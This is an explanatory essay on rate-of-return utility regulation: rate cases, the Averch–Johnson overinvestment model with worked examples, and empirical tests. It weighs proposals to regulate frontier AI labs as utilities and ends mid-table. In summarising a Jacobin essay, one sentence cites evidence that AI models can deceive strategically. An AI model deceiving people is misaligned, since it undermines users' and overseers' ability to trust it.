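# Rate-of-return regulation and its lessons for regulating frontier AI developers

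## How utility prices are set, and what it would mean to regulate AI developers the same way

Rate-of-return regulation, also called cost-of-service regulation, controls the prices of a monopoly, usually a privately owned electricity, gas or water company. A public commission adds up what the company spends to provide its service, allows it a set percentage return on the capital it has invested, and fixes prices that should bring in the total. Most for-profit utilities in the United States still operate under this method, according to *Rate Players* (2026) by Gillett, who chaired Connecticut's utility regulator for six years.

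Economists have argued since 1962 that rate-of-return regulation rewards companies for overspending on capital, and that commissions come to side with the companies they oversee. These criticisms now matter beyond the utility business because some writers want governments to treat frontier AI developers as public utilities. These developers ("labs" for short) are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Whether labs would have the same problems depends a good deal on what "utility" means, since the word covers several kinds of rule, and price control is only one.

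### Why some companies get a monopoly and a regulator

*When Monopoly Comes Naturally* (Borenstein, 2026) gives the example of a city where two water companies serve different houses on the same blocks. Both companies would have to lay pipes down every street, when one set of pipes could supply everybody. Economists call such a market a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve it more cheaply than several can. The firm's average cost per unit keeps falling as it supplies more, up to the total quantity that customers demand.

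The Flaw's *Overcharged* (2026) recounts how the first electricity distribution companies in American cities competed with each other and left duplicate wires crisscrossing the cities.

A company with no rivals tends to charge high prices. Governments have mostly responded either by running the service themselves or by letting a private company run it and controlling its prices. Borenstein notes that people still dispute which serves customers better. Private companies preferred regulation to public ownership. Samuel Insull, the utility magnate, wrote in 1910 that "the obligations of monopoly must be accepted", and according to Phenomenal World (2026), he aimed to keep cities from taking over the business. Under the resulting bargain, which is still in force in most states, the company gets an exclusive territory and in exchange must serve everyone there and submit its prices and investments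 to a commission.

Falling average cost also creates a pricing problem. Borenstein compares a price of 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is what it costs society to supply one more unit, with a price of 40 cents. At 12 cents, customers use electricity whenever it is worth more to them than it costs to produce, but the company cannot pay for its poles, wires and tree trimming. At 40 cents, the company covers those costs, but some people who would have bought a heat pump or an electric car decide against it. Commissions generally assume that prices must cover the whole cost, and then argue over how to divide it among customers.

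### The revenue formula

The total that prices must bring in is the revenue requirement:

revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + (allowed return × rate base)

Operating costs are things like fuel, wages and repairs. Customers generally pay these without any markup, as American Affairs' *How Will Data Centers Pay for Power?* explains. Depreciation pays back the original price of long-lived equipment, a slice each year. The rate base is the value of the capital on which the company may earn a return, after subtracting the depreciation so far. The allowed return, which economists write as *s*, is the percentage the company may earn on that base. It covers both the interest on the company's debt and a profit for its shareholders. (Real commissions also add taxes, which make no difference to the logic here.)

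A hypothetical utility with a rate base of $10 billion and an allowed return of 8% has a return of $800 million a year. Adding operating costs of $2.2 billion and depreciation of $500 million gives a revenue requirement of $3.5 billion. Dividing that by sales of 25 billion kilowatt-hours gives an average price of 14 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Whether $800 million is generous depends on the cost of capital (*r*), the return investors need before they will fund the company. If *r* is also 8%, the $800 million just pays investors for the use of their money. If *r* is 7%, the company has $100 million a year left over.

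The company in the example has an incentive to keep building. If its managers cut operating costs by $100 million, customers get all of that saving once the commission resets prices, and the company's return is still $800 million. If they build $1 billion of new substations instead, the return rises by $80 million in the first full year. If they build nothing at all, a year's depreciation shrinks the rate base to $9.5 billion and the return to $760 million, so the company has to keep investing just to maintain its return. American Affairs calls the result a "spend more, make more" system. Whether utilities actually waste capital because of it is an empirical question that the arithmetic alone cannot settle.

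### A rate case, step by step

Commissions apply the formula in a proceeding called a rate case, which begins when the company requests new prices and submits evidence of its costs. US utilities requested a record $31 billion in increases in 2025, according to Flood (2026), in *Governing the Grid*.

The filing is based on a test year, a twelve-month period whose costs and sales stand in for those of the years when the new prices will apply. Some commissions use a past year and adjust it for known changes, while others accept a forecast. A past year will understate costs when costs are rising, but a forecast makes it easier for the company to overstate them.

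The commission then conducts a prudence review to check whether the company's spending was reasonable. The usual American test is what a sensible manager would have done with the information available at the time, so a project that turned out badly can still pass. If the commission finds a cost imprudent, it can bar the company from charging customers for it, and the shareholders take the loss.

The commission then picks the allowed return after hearing from expert witnesses for the company and its customers, who disagree about what investors need. In the example above, each percentage point is worth $100 million a year. Finally, the commission divides the revenue requirement by expected sales and splits the total among classes of customer, such as households, shops and factories. The prices hold until the next rate case, an interval economists call regulatory lag. During that time, the company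 keeps any savings and bears any overruns.

AI companies already appear in these hearings as customers. Knowledge Problem's *Paying for Power in the Age of AI* describes how the utility AEP Ohio stopped taking new service requests from data centres around Columbus in March 2023. The pause froze more than 50 projects with a combined demand of over 30 gigawatts. A special tariff replaced the pause in mid-2025. Any data centre of 25 megawatts or more must now sign a 12-year contract and pay for at least 85% of the capacity it reserves, whether or not it uses that much. AEP argued that other customers would otherwise pay for equipment built for data centres that might never need it. The worry about overbuilding had some basis, since AEP later cut its own demand forecast from roughly 30 gigawatts to about 13. Critics instead took the cut as evidence that the company had locked in harsh terms based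 on an inflated forecast.

No commission has held a rate case for an AI lab, so what one would look like has to be inferred from the formula. Operating costs would include salaries, electricity and rented compute (the chips and data-centre capacity that train and run AI models). The rate base would include the lab's own chips and data centres. The unit of sale would probably be the token, the small piece of text or other data that models process and by which labs already charge many customers. The commission would have to decide whether the cost of training a model is an operating cost or an asset. If it is an asset, someone would have to estimate how many years a model lasts before a better one replaces it. The commission would also have to judge whether spending on a failed training run was prudent, which looks much harder than judging the same thing about a substation.

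### What people mean by regulating AI like a utility

Most advocates of regulating AI developers as utilities are not thinking of rate cases. Utility law is old and broad. *AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) lists railroads, telegraphs, banks, grain elevators and blacksmiths who shod horses among the businesses it has covered. Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt, says lawmakers chose these businesses by family resemblance and never applied one blueprint to all of them. Common features include natural monopoly, network effects, where a service gains value as more people use it, and high costs of switching to a rival.

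So "regulate AI like a utility" can mean any of these:

- control of prices or profits, whether by rate-of-return regulation or by a price cap, which is a limit fixed in advance for some years that does not follow the firm's own costs;
- a duty to serve all customers on equal terms;
- separation of business lines, so that (for instance) a company that rents out computing power may not also sell AI applications that run on it;
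- licensing of entry, so that a company needs a permit before it can offer the service;
- safety oversight, meaning tests, standards and the power to stop something dangerous.

A government can adopt licensing, safety inspections or price controls without adopting the others. US airlines need licences and undergo safety inspections, but they have set their own domestic fares since deregulation in 1978.

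The fullest application of these tools to AI is Sitaraman and Narechania's *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2023. The paper divided the industry into a "stack" of four layers (chips, cloud computing, models and applications) and argued that a few firms dominated much of it. It put Nvidia's share of the market for AI graphics chips at 80 to 95% and said three firms controlled cloud computing. It also argued that machine learning has the characteristics of a natural monopoly, which is open to dispute.

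Their remedies cover most of the list. They would separate cloud computing from the layers above it, so that a cloud company could not favour its own AI products, and would require chip makers, cloud providers and model developers to serve customers on equal terms. Licences could keep unsafe models off the market, and might also prevent the kind of wasteful race in which American railroads built rival tracks and then went bankrupt or merged. They also propose a public option, a government-run cloud service that would compete with private ones. They are much more cautious on prices. They mention rate-setting, including a reasonable return on invested capital, as a tool regulators have used elsewhere, but they don't propose limiting profits in AI. Instead, they ask cloud providers for "transparent, uniform, publicly available prices" and suggest that licensing for model developers could include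 checks on fair pricing.

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) also aims for equal treatment. It focuses on the model layer, where many start-ups depend on a handful of developers, and calls for a rule like net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must carry all traffic on the same terms. Advocates of equal terms often cite the railroads as a precedent. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* recalls that Standard Oil secretly received rebates of up to 50% while farmers paid full price, until regulators imposed standard accounts and open rate schedules. That article, however, is about regulating cloud computing rather than AI developers.

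In an October 2026 post, Sitaraman asks which layers of the AI stack warrant regulation and which tools suit each layer. He says utility law exists to prevent abuses such as poor service, favouritism and gaps in access, as well as high prices, and stresses that it has often sped up an industry's growth.

Jacobin's July 2025 essay *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* argues for utility regulation because of AI's dangers and its effect on jobs. It opens with OpenAI's warning that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, and with evidence that models can deceive strategically. It also proposes a public jobs programme for displaced workers. These concerns are reasons for safety oversight and income support, but limiting a lab's rate of return would not do much to make models safer or replace lost wages.

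At a BlackRock infrastructure summit in March 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared the intelligence of the future to electricity and water, a utility that customers would "buy from us" by metered use. Dellinger (2026), in *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*, read this as a hint that the government would have to subsidise the industry. Whatever he meant, Altman's remark describes a way of selling AI and does not call for a commission to set the price, although people often quote him as if he supported utility-style regulation.

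Altman has been more willing to discuss public ownership, the alternative that Insull was trying to prevent. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would give the public a 50% stake in the top labs through a fund of roughly $7 trillion and pay taxpayers $1,000 a year (Wright, 2026, *Bernie Sanders' New AI Bill Would Pay Americans $1,000 a Year*). Altman told Sanders that he also wanted the public to hold equity in AI companies but could not support a 50% stake, according to *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026). A public stake gives citizens a share of the companies' profits but does not limit those profits.

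As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a proposal for full rate-of-return regulation of frontier labs, with a rate base, an allowed return and a rate case. The closest proposal may be *After the AI Crash*, a March 2026 white paper that includes "utility-style regulation" among reforms for Congress to consider if AI investment collapses. The summary of the paper in Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* does not mention an allowed return.

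The milder proposals could plausibly lead to full rate regulation, however. Sitaraman and Narechania point out that a duty to serve everyone is worthless if the company can set a prohibitive price. Requiring the same price for all customers does not quite fix this. A lab that sells access to its model and also sells its own coding assistant could charge everyone the same very high price, its own product included, because whatever its own product pays stays within the company. To stop this, a regulator has to decide what price is too high, and utility law already has a standard, which is cost plus a reasonable return. This is an inference about where equal-access rules might lead, but it is a reason to take the utility record seriously before anyone proposes a rate case for a lab.

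### Price regulation and safety regulation

A price regulator protects customers from paying too much, while a safety regulator protects anyone the product might hurt, including people who never bought it. American nuclear power has both. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses a reactor as safe to run, and in many states a separate utility commission decides whether customers must pay for it.

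Most current US proposals for regulating frontier AI address safety. Writers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that a frontier AI law should apply to large developers as companies, not to particular models or uses. Utility law also targets companies, but this proposal addresses risk and leaves prices alone. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published detailed views on regulating frontier AI in the summer of 2026. The leading bills in Congress also address safety, not prices. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) urges Congress to go further and create a new expert agency, arguing that the markets beneath AI, such as cloud computing and app stores, never got proper rules of their own. Such an agency could in principle hold any of the powers listed above.

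Rate-of-return regulation would change who pays for the safety measures a regulator requires. Suppose a safety regulator orders a lab to spend $200 million on securing its data centres. A lab that sets its own prices must cover whatever it can't pass on to customers without losing them, so it has a reason to do the work cheaply, perhaps too cheaply. A lab under rate-of-return regulation would ask to recover the cost in its next rate case. If the commission accepted the spending as prudent capital investment, customers would repay the $200 million over time and, at an allowed return of 8%, the lab would earn $16 million on it in the first year.

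## Theory: why a limit on the rate of return can reward too much capital

The $16 million that the lab would earn on its security spending is a profit only if its investors would have accepted a return below 8%. The argument that rate-of-return regulation rewards overbuilding depends on the allowed return (*s*) exceeding the cost of capital (*r*).

Joskow (2007) explains in *Regulation of natural monopoly* that if a commission sets *s* equal to *r* and lets a company recover the original cost of an asset through depreciation, the payments over the asset's life have a present value equal to what the company paid. The company therefore neither gains nor loses by building.

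Now suppose investors need 7%, the commission allows 8%, and the company builds a $1 billion asset that depreciates evenly over 20 years. The extra percentage point brings in $10 million in the first year and a little less each year after. On the day the asset enters the rate base, all the extra payments together are worth about $67 million. The company gets this money even if something cheaper would have served customers just as well, as long as the commission accepts the spending as prudent.

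### The Averch–Johnson model

Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, worked out what a profit-seeking monopoly would do under such a rule. The firm produces its output from capital (K, in dollars) and labour (L). Each dollar of capital costs *r* a year and each unit of labour costs a wage *w*. They assume capital never wears out, so the model has no depreciation. R(K, L) is the revenue from selling the output.

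An unregulated monopoly chooses K and L to maximise

profit = R(K, L) − rK − wL

An unregulated monopolist adds capital until the last dollar invested brings in just *r*, the cost of capital, in extra revenue. It adds labour until the last unit brings in just *w*, the wage. Its price is too high and its output too low, but it produces that output at the lowest possible cost.

The commission then limits what the firm has left after paying for labour to *s* per dollar of capital:

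R(K, L) − wL ≤ sK

For the limit to matter, *s* has to be lower than the return the firm would earn without regulation. It also has to be higher than *r*. Subtracting rK from both sides gives

profit ≤ (s − r)K

So a firm that has reached the limit makes a profit of s − r on each dollar of capital, and it can increase its total profit only by using more capital.

The firm can't just add capital, however, because the whole stock has to earn *s* on average. To employ more capital, it cuts its price, sells more and builds more, until the average return falls to *s*. Netz (1998), a survey of price regulation, reports the economist David Baron's point that a firm in this position would like the commission to set a low price, because higher sales give it a reason to own more capital.

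The exact condition comes from a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which measures how much profit would rise if the commission let the firm keep one more dollar. The firm maximises

R − rK − wL − λ(R − wL − sK)

Write R_K for the marginal revenue from capital, meaning the extra revenue from one more dollar of it. Setting the derivative with respect to K to zero gives

R_K − r − λ(R_K − s) = 0

and rearranging gives

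R_K = r − λ(s − r)/(1 − λ)

The same step for labour gives (1 − λ)(R_L − w) = 0, so R_L = w, as before regulation. When the limit binds, λ lies between 0 and 1, and the term after the minus sign is positive. The firm therefore faces the true price of labour but acts as if capital cost less than *r*. As a result, it uses more capital, relative to labour, than the cheapest way of producing its output would require, which is known as the Averch–Johnson effect.

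### A worked example

Suppose R = A·K^0.4·L^0.4, where A is a constant that reflects the size of the market, and *r* is 8%. Marginal revenue from capital is then 0.4 × R/K. An unregulated firm sets this equal to 8%, so each dollar of capital brings in 20 cents of revenue. Labour costs 40% of revenue, or 8 cents, which leaves an unregulated return of 12 cents per dollar, or 12%. Assume the firm has $100 million of capital at this point.

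Now the commission sets *s* at 10%. Labour still costs 40% of revenue, so the other 60% has to equal 10% of capital, and revenue per dollar of capital has to fall from 20 cents to 16.7. Once the firm adjusts its labour, revenue grows as the two-thirds power of capital. Cutting revenue per dollar of capital by a factor of 1.2 therefore requires 1.2³, or 1.73, times as much capital.

Marginal revenue from capital is now 0.4 × 16.7%, or 6.7%. With λ at 0.4, the firm treats capital that costs 8% as if it cost 6.7%. Capital rises by 73% and labour by 44%, so the capital–labour ratio is 20% above the one that minimises cost.

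R combines technology and demand, so calculating the price requires the further assumption that doubling both inputs doubles output. The exponents of 0.4 then imply a demand elasticity of 5, meaning that a 1% price cut raises sales by about 5%. Output rises by 58% and price falls by about 9%. The table repeats the calculation for tighter limits.

| Allowed return | Capital | Price, against no limit | Capital–labour ratio, against the cheapest | Cost, against the minimum for that output | Yearly profit |
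|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (firm earns 12%) | $100m | – | equal | equal | $4.0m |
| 10% | $173m | −9% | +20% | +0.4% | $3.5m |
| 9% | $237m | −13% | +33% | +1.0% | $2.4m |
| Just above 8% | $337m | −18% | +50% | +2.1% | almost nothing |

The harm in the 10% row is much smaller than the 73% rise in capital suggests, because most of the new capital is needed to supply more output. Supplying 58% more output in the cheapest way would have taken 58% more capital, and the firm uses about 10% more than that. The waste is around $0.1 million a year on total costs of $25 million, because replacing a little labour with capital near the cheapest mix hardly changes total cost. Customers save about $1.7 million a year just on the quantity they were already buying.

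The 0.4% figure depends heavily on the assumption that customers are very responsive to price. With the same technology and an elasticity of 2, the unregulated firm would earn 24%, and a 10% limit would lead it to treat capital as if it cost only 3.3%. Its costs would then be about 10% above the minimum, though its price would still fall by about 35%. Less responsive customers give the firm more market power, so a given limit constrains it more and distorts its choices more. Most estimates of the elasticity for household electricity are below 1, and this version of the model doesn't work in that range because an unregulated monopoly would keep raising its price forever. The example therefore shows the direction of the effect much better than its size.

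The table also shows that the closer the commission pushes *s* towards *r*, the more capital the firm wants. Baumol and Klevorick (1970) call this result paradoxical in *Input Choices and Rate-of Return Regulation*. A lower *s* reduces the profit on each dollar of capital, but it also lowers the return that the whole stock has to earn, so the firm can employ more capital. The incentive disappears only when *s* reaches *r*, because profit is then zero whatever the firm does, and it has no reason to prefer one amount of capital to another.

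A commission therefore can't count on reducing the distortion by lowering the allowed return, though it might still want a low return because customers gain from lower prices. Joskow describes 1971 work by Klevorick and by Sheshinski on the value of *s* that best balances cheaper service against a worse mix of inputs. Calculating that value would require knowing the firm's technology, input prices and demand. A regulator who knew all of that could work out the right mix and penalise the firm for departing from it.

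### Entering other markets at a loss

Averch and Johnson's paper has a second result, which gets less attention. If the commission counts capital from several markets in one rate base, the firm has an incentive to expand into markets where it loses money. It may drive out rivals there, or discourage them from entering, even when they have lower costs.

The formula for R_K explains why. In the worked example with *s* at 10%, the firm behaves as if capital cost 6.7%, and it does so wherever it can add capital to the rate base. Suppose a small second market needs $3 million of capital. An ordinary competitor has to earn $240,000 a year there to satisfy its investors. The regulated firm will accept $200,000, so it can win the market from a rival whose yearly costs are almost $40,000 lower. It loses money on the new business, but the extra capital lets it charge customers in its home market enough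 to make up the difference.

For the limit on the rate of return to encourage expansion into other markets, the firm must have some unused power to raise prices at home, and the commission must let at least part of the capital used in those other markets into the rate base. Netz says commissions commonly let such capital in because a company's businesses share costs that are hard to divide. Averch and Johnson applied their analysis to the American telephone and telegraph industry, and according to Netz they thought the descriptive evidence on AT&T fitted both results, overinvestment and expansion into other markets.

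Grawe (1983), in *Intra-Firm Subsidization and Regulation*, a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, called the claim about loss-making entry an "unproven conjecture" and set out to prove it. Grawe found an incentive to enter markets at a loss under both rate-of-return regulation and a rule that allows a percentage mark-up on all costs, so the incentive doesn't depend on treating capital differently from other costs. Entry is also a better way around the limit than plain waste, because a firm that wastes a dollar to justify higher prices loses the whole dollar, whereas customers in the new market repay most of what the firm spends to serve them.

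Grawe concluded that a commission has to choose between restricting which markets the firm may enter and studying costs and demand for each of its products. The restriction is much easier to enforce, which is one argument for rules that separate a utility's business lines.

### Which claims survived

Economists spent much of the 1970s extending the model, and some popular versions of it turned out to be wrong. Baumol and Klevorick separate two claims. The first is that the regulated firm uses a higher capital–labour ratio than the cheapest ratio for the output it actually produces. The second is that it uses a higher ratio, and produces more, than it would without regulation. They showed that the second claim is false, although many economists believed Averch and Johnson had proved it.

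Both claims are true in the worked example because the cheapest ratio of capital to labour is the same at every scale. If larger plants needed less capital per worker, regulation could lead a firm to grow and end up with a lower ratio than before, while still using too much capital for its new size. Comparing a firm's ratio before and after regulation is therefore a poor test of the theory. Baumol and Klevorick also discuss the proposition that managers who pursue sales instead of profit would favour labour under the same limit.

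In the model, the firm uses all the capital it buys. The most common misreading is that the model predicts gold-plating, meaning spending on assets or quality that customers would not pay for. Zajac showed in 1970, with a geometric version of the model, that the firm has no reason to buy useless capital. Suppose the firm in the example bought $1 million of machinery and left it idle. It would owe investors $80,000 a year but earn no extra revenue. If it raised its price to cover this, it would sell less and need less of its productive capital. A machine that replaces some workers, even inefficiently, helps to earn the return owed on it. Joskow cites Bailey's 1973 book for the same conclusion, that the firm uses everything it buys and is inefficient only in the proportions of its inputs.

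So the Averch–Johnson effect is a utility building an automated plant when a cheaper one with a larger crew would have been enough. It doesn't explain a marble lobby, which managers might build because they enjoy it and know that customers will pay. Joskow makes a similar point about managers who don't try hard to keep costs down. He says this slack is quite different from the inefficiency in the model, and that it is what concerns policymakers and what studies of regulation and privatisation have found.

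The size of the effect also depends on how easily the firm can replace labour with capital. If the technology fixes the proportions, say one driver per bus, the firm has no mix to distort. But Zajac's argument is weaker in this case, because a firm under a very tight limit could cut its price until further sales no longer paid for the extra labour, and still earn more than *s*. It could then enlarge its rate base only by adding idle capital, and would profit from doing so. A prudence review should catch an unused bus, but spare capacity in a power system is harder to judge.

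### When the incentive is weak

A limit on the rate of return rewards extra capital only if the allowed return exceeds the cost of capital. Averch (2018), in *Averch–Johnson Effect*, describes the difference as "pure profit", and without it the firm gains nothing by adding to its rate base. Rothwell and Eastman (1986), in *A Note on Allowed and Realized Rates of Return*, checked whether American electric utilities met this condition by comparing the returns that state commissions allowed from 1973 to 1982 with an estimate of the cost of capital based on stock-market returns. The allowed return was 0.4 to 2 percentage points higher than the cost of capital from 1973 to 1978, about equal in 1979, 0.8 points lower in 1980, 1.8 points lower in 1981, and about equal again in 1982.

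Rothwell and Eastman also estimated the cost of capital with a measure that regulators used, based on utilities' recently reported profits. The allowed return exceeded this estimate in every year. The stock-market estimate is closer to the model's *r* because it is meant to measure what investors could earn elsewhere, although it depends on assumptions about how much extra return shareholders demand for risk. Actual returns also fell short of allowed returns from 1974 on, by more than a percentage point in 1981, so even a generous allowance didn't guarantee a profit on new capital.

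Joskow's simpler check is to divide a utility's market value by the book value of its assets. A ratio above 1 means investors expect the utility to earn more than its cost of capital. For US electric utilities, the ratio has varied widely but has exceeded 1 in most periods, so the condition seems to have held often, though not always.

The commission also has almost no role in the model. Joskow points out that Averch and Johnson's regulator knows the firm's cost of capital but nothing about its technology, costs or demand, and passes every cost into prices immediately. Real commissions can refuse to let a firm recover the cost of a plant through its prices. Economists mostly expected that reviewing investments in hindsight would deter firms from building enough. Netz's survey describes two papers by Lyon with more mixed results. In the first (1991), hindsight reviews discourage large, risky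 projects and move the firm closer to the cheapest mix of inputs. In the second (1992), reviews of contracts for inputs such as fuel lead the firm to hold more capital.

Regulatory lag also weakens the incentive, because the savings the firm keeps between rate cases include savings from using less capital. Suppose a utility can meet a need with either $100 million of equipment or extra staff at $7 million a year. At an *r* of 8%, the equipment costs $8 million a year, so the staff are cheaper. With *s* at 10% and no lag, the utility makes $2 million a year from the equipment and nothing from the staff, so it buys the equipment.

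Suppose the commission has just set prices on the assumption that the utility will buy the equipment, which adds $10 million a year to revenue, and won't review them for three years. If the utility hires the staff instead, it keeps $3 million a year until the next rate case and nothing afterwards. At 8% interest, that is worth about $8 million today, while the equipment's excess return of $2 million a year forever is worth $25 million, so the utility still buys the equipment. It would hire the staff only if prices stayed fixed for more than 14 years. A shorter lag can outweigh a smaller excess return. With *s* at 8.5%, the equipment would bring only $0.5 million a year, while hiring the staff would save $1.5 million a year until the next rate case, so a lag of a little over five years would be enough.

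How long lags last depends on what prompts a commission to act. *A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism*, a 1987 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, observes that the Averch–Johnson model assumes commissions care mainly about the rate of return. Joskow (1974) argued in *Inflation and environmental concern* that commissions cared more about keeping prices from rising, and seldom checked the return of a utility that didn't need a price increase. In the 1950s and 1960s, when falling costs let many electric utilities hold or cut their prices, a company could go years without a formal review. Inflation then sent utilities back to their commissions much more often.

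If Joskow was right, the incentive to overbuild should have been weak before the late 1960s and stronger once rate cases became frequent. But Rothwell and Eastman's figures suggest that the excess return had disappeared by about 1979. If both are right, the model fitted American electric utilities best in the mid-1970s, a much shorter period than its fame would suggest.

### When a regulated firm builds too little

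The argument so far assumes that the firm trusts the commission to keep prices high enough to cover its investment. Suppose a plant costs $5 million a year to run and must earn another $8 million a year to satisfy investors. The firm will build it only if it expects at least $13 million a year in revenue. Once the plant is built, the firm will keep running it for anything above $5 million, because it can't get the construction money back. A commission that cares only about today's customers then has a reason to cut prices. A firm that expects this will build too little or nothing. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and it pushes investment in the opposite direction from the Averch–Johnson effect.

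*Sequential Equilibrium Investment by a Regulated Firm* (Besanko and Spulber, 1992) models a regulator who can't commit to future prices and sets them after seeing what the firm has invested. The firm underinvests when the regulator knows everything it knows. It underinvests less when it has private information, because its investment reveals some of that information to the regulator. The regulator ends up following a schedule that ties the rate of return to the amount invested, and could credibly announce that schedule in advance.

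Besanko and Spulber's finding that a firm's private information reduces underinvestment may not be robust, because they assumed that customers buy the same amount whatever the price. Urbiztondo (1990), in *Investment Without Regulatory Commitment*, extended an earlier version of their framework to customers who respond to price and found that private information makes underinvestment worse. In both versions, underinvestment is a danger when the regulator can't commit.

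Price caps have the same weakness if the regulator can change them early. *Price cap regulation with limited commitment* (Bouvard and Jullien, 2025) studies a network operator whose regulator can revise the cap at random times. In one outcome, the operator breaks even, and it invests too little so that the regulator has no reason to lower the cap. In another, the operator makes a profit, and periods of high prices and heavy investment alternate with periods of low prices and shrinking capacity.

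American law gives utility investors some protection. Joskow recounts how commissions and courts came to accept a principle Justice Louis Brandeis proposed in a 1923 dissent, that investors should recover the original cost of any prudent investment, along with a return on it. In the *Hope* decision of 1944, the Supreme Court said that rates are acceptable if they let a company attract capital and compensate investors for risk. These rules make it harder for a commission to cut prices once a plant is built. They also provide the steady return on the rate base that the Averch–Johnson effect requires. Utilities therefore have a reason to build too much if a commission sets the return above the cost of capital, and too little if it might break its promise to let them recover their investment.

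## Statistical studies: did regulated utilities buy too much capital?

To test for the Averch–Johnson effect, economists compare the capital a utility used with the capital it would have used to produce the same output at the lowest cost. They can't observe the second amount, so they have to estimate it. The best-known tests use data from American electric utilities, which have long had to report their costs in detail.

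### Tests from the 1970s and 1980s

A firm that produces at the lowest cost gets the same extra output from the last dollar it spends on each input. If the last dollar spent on capital adds less output than the last dollar spent on fuel, the firm has too much capital. Courville (1974) estimated how the output of power plants depended on their inputs and made this comparison. Spann (1974) used a more flexible equation and estimated λ, the multiplier from the Averch–Johnson model, which is zero if the limit on the return has no effect. Both found too much capital, as did Cowing (1978). Boyes (1976) also tested the model on power plants and found no sign of the Averch–Johnson effect.

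Petersen (1975), in *An Empirical Test of Regulatory Effects*, tested the model's odd prediction that a firm uses more capital as the commission pushes the allowed return down towards the cost of capital. Petersen collected data on costs, input prices and output in electric power production, and built three measures of how commissions set the allowed return. Where allowed returns were lower, costs were higher and capital made up a larger share of them. This result is more persuasive than a finding that utilities had a lot of capital, because the prediction is specific. But a commission might also hold down the return of a company that had just built an expensive plant, which would produce the same correlation.

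*A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism*, by Israilevich and Kowalewski, tested the Averch–Johnson model against Joskow's view that commissions mostly act when a utility asks for higher prices. It used data on Ohio's seven major electric utilities from 1965 to 1982. All seven burned coal and answered to the same commission, so differences in technology and regulation were less likely to distort the results. The utilities rarely asked for rate hearings in the late 1960s but often did after the mid-1970s. The Averch–Johnson model implies equal waste before and after 1974, while Joskow's view implies more waste afterwards.

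Israilevich and Kowalewski assumed that each utility behaved as if an input cost some multiple of its market price. If the multiple is the same for every input, the utility has chosen the cheapest mix. They estimated the multiples separately for 1965–1973 and 1974–1982, and used them to calculate how much the distortion added to costs. Their measure of inefficiency averaged 67% in the earlier period and 83% in the later one, which fits Joskow's account better. But they also estimated that regulation slowed technical progress by 0.64 percentage points a year in the earlier period and 0.44 in the later one, which is the reverse of what Joskow would expect.

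These inefficiency figures are hard to believe. Atkinson and Halvorsen (1984), whose method the Ohio study adapted, found losses of only 9% among utilities in 1970. Israilevich and Kowalewski attribute the difference to slower technical progress, which data from a single year can't capture.

The Ohio estimates also seem to be evidence against excess capital. At market prices, labour was the utilities' largest cost from 1974 to 1982. At the prices implied by the utilities' behaviour, labour was the smallest cost and capital the largest. The utilities therefore acted as though labour were cheaper, relative to capital, than it was, which leads a firm to hire too many workers. If the estimates are right, Ohio's utilities became more wasteful once rate cases were frequent, but not in the way Averch and Johnson described.

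Economists have viewed the evidence for the effect as quite weak, according to Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025), in *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*, who blame the design of the studies:

- Many studies compared different companies with each other. A utility that serves scattered farms needs more wire per customer than one that serves a city, whatever its commission does.
- Some used data on individual power plants. Such data can't show whether the company should have built the plant at all, or how much it spent on its network.
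- Others had very small samples. The Ohio study, with seven companies, is an example.

Rothwell and Eastman add that most studies of electric utilities used the return a company earned instead of the return its commission allowed. A badly run utility has high costs and earns a low return, so in these studies bad management can look like strict regulation.

Because of these problems, the early tests didn't establish the effect, but they were also too crude to rule out a modest distortion.

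### How far allowed returns exceed the cost of capital

More recent research starts with whether the allowed return exceeds the cost of capital, as the theory requires. Most of the dispute is about the return on equity, the rate the commission lets shareholders earn on the part of the rate base they finance (usually about half). There is little argument about the interest rate on the company's debt because the company can document the rates on its loans, but the return that shareholders require is harder to establish. In Dunkle Werner and Jarvis's data, electric utilities requested an average return on equity of 13.2% and received 12.3%, while the requested and approved returns on debt were both about 7.4%.

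*Regulated equity returns* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2019) compared the return on equity in 1,596 electricity rate cases with the yield on ten-year US Treasury notes, a nearly riskless investment. The difference averaged 2.8 percentage points in 1980 and 6.7 points in 2018. Shareholders need some premium over Treasuries because they can lose money, but it isn't obvious why the premium should have more than doubled.

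The standard way to calculate the premium is the capital asset pricing model, which most commissions say they use for electric utilities:

cost of equity = riskless rate + β × market risk premium

The market risk premium is the extra return investors expect from shares in general, and β measures how strongly a company's shares move with the market. According to this model, the premium for utilities could have grown because the companies took on more debt, their business became riskier, or investors wanted more compensation for risk. Rode and Fischbeck found the opposite in all three cases. Utilities' debt, for example, fell from 1.74 times their equity in the early 1980s to 1.05 times in 2014–2018. Rode and Fischbeck also checked 15 large utilities and found that they earned, on average, 96% of the high returns that commissions allowed.

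Rode and Fischbeck took no position on the right premium. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis tried to measure the excess, using more than 3,500 electricity and gas rate cases from 1980 to 2022. The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If the riskless rate is 3% and β is 0.7, the cost of equity is about 6.2% with a market risk premium of 4.5%, and about 8.3% with a premium of 7.5%. Both premiums are within the range that experts use. If the commission allows 9.5%, the excess is 3.3 points with the lower premium and 1.2 with the higher one. A commission setting a return for an AI lab would presumably face an even wider range, because it couldn't draw on decades of share prices for similar companies.

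The table gives some of Dunkle Werner and Jarvis's estimates, in percentage points, of how far the allowed return on equity exceeded the cost of equity.

| How the cost of equity is estimated | 1998 | 2006 | 2014 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asset pricing model, central assumptions | 2.0 | −0.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
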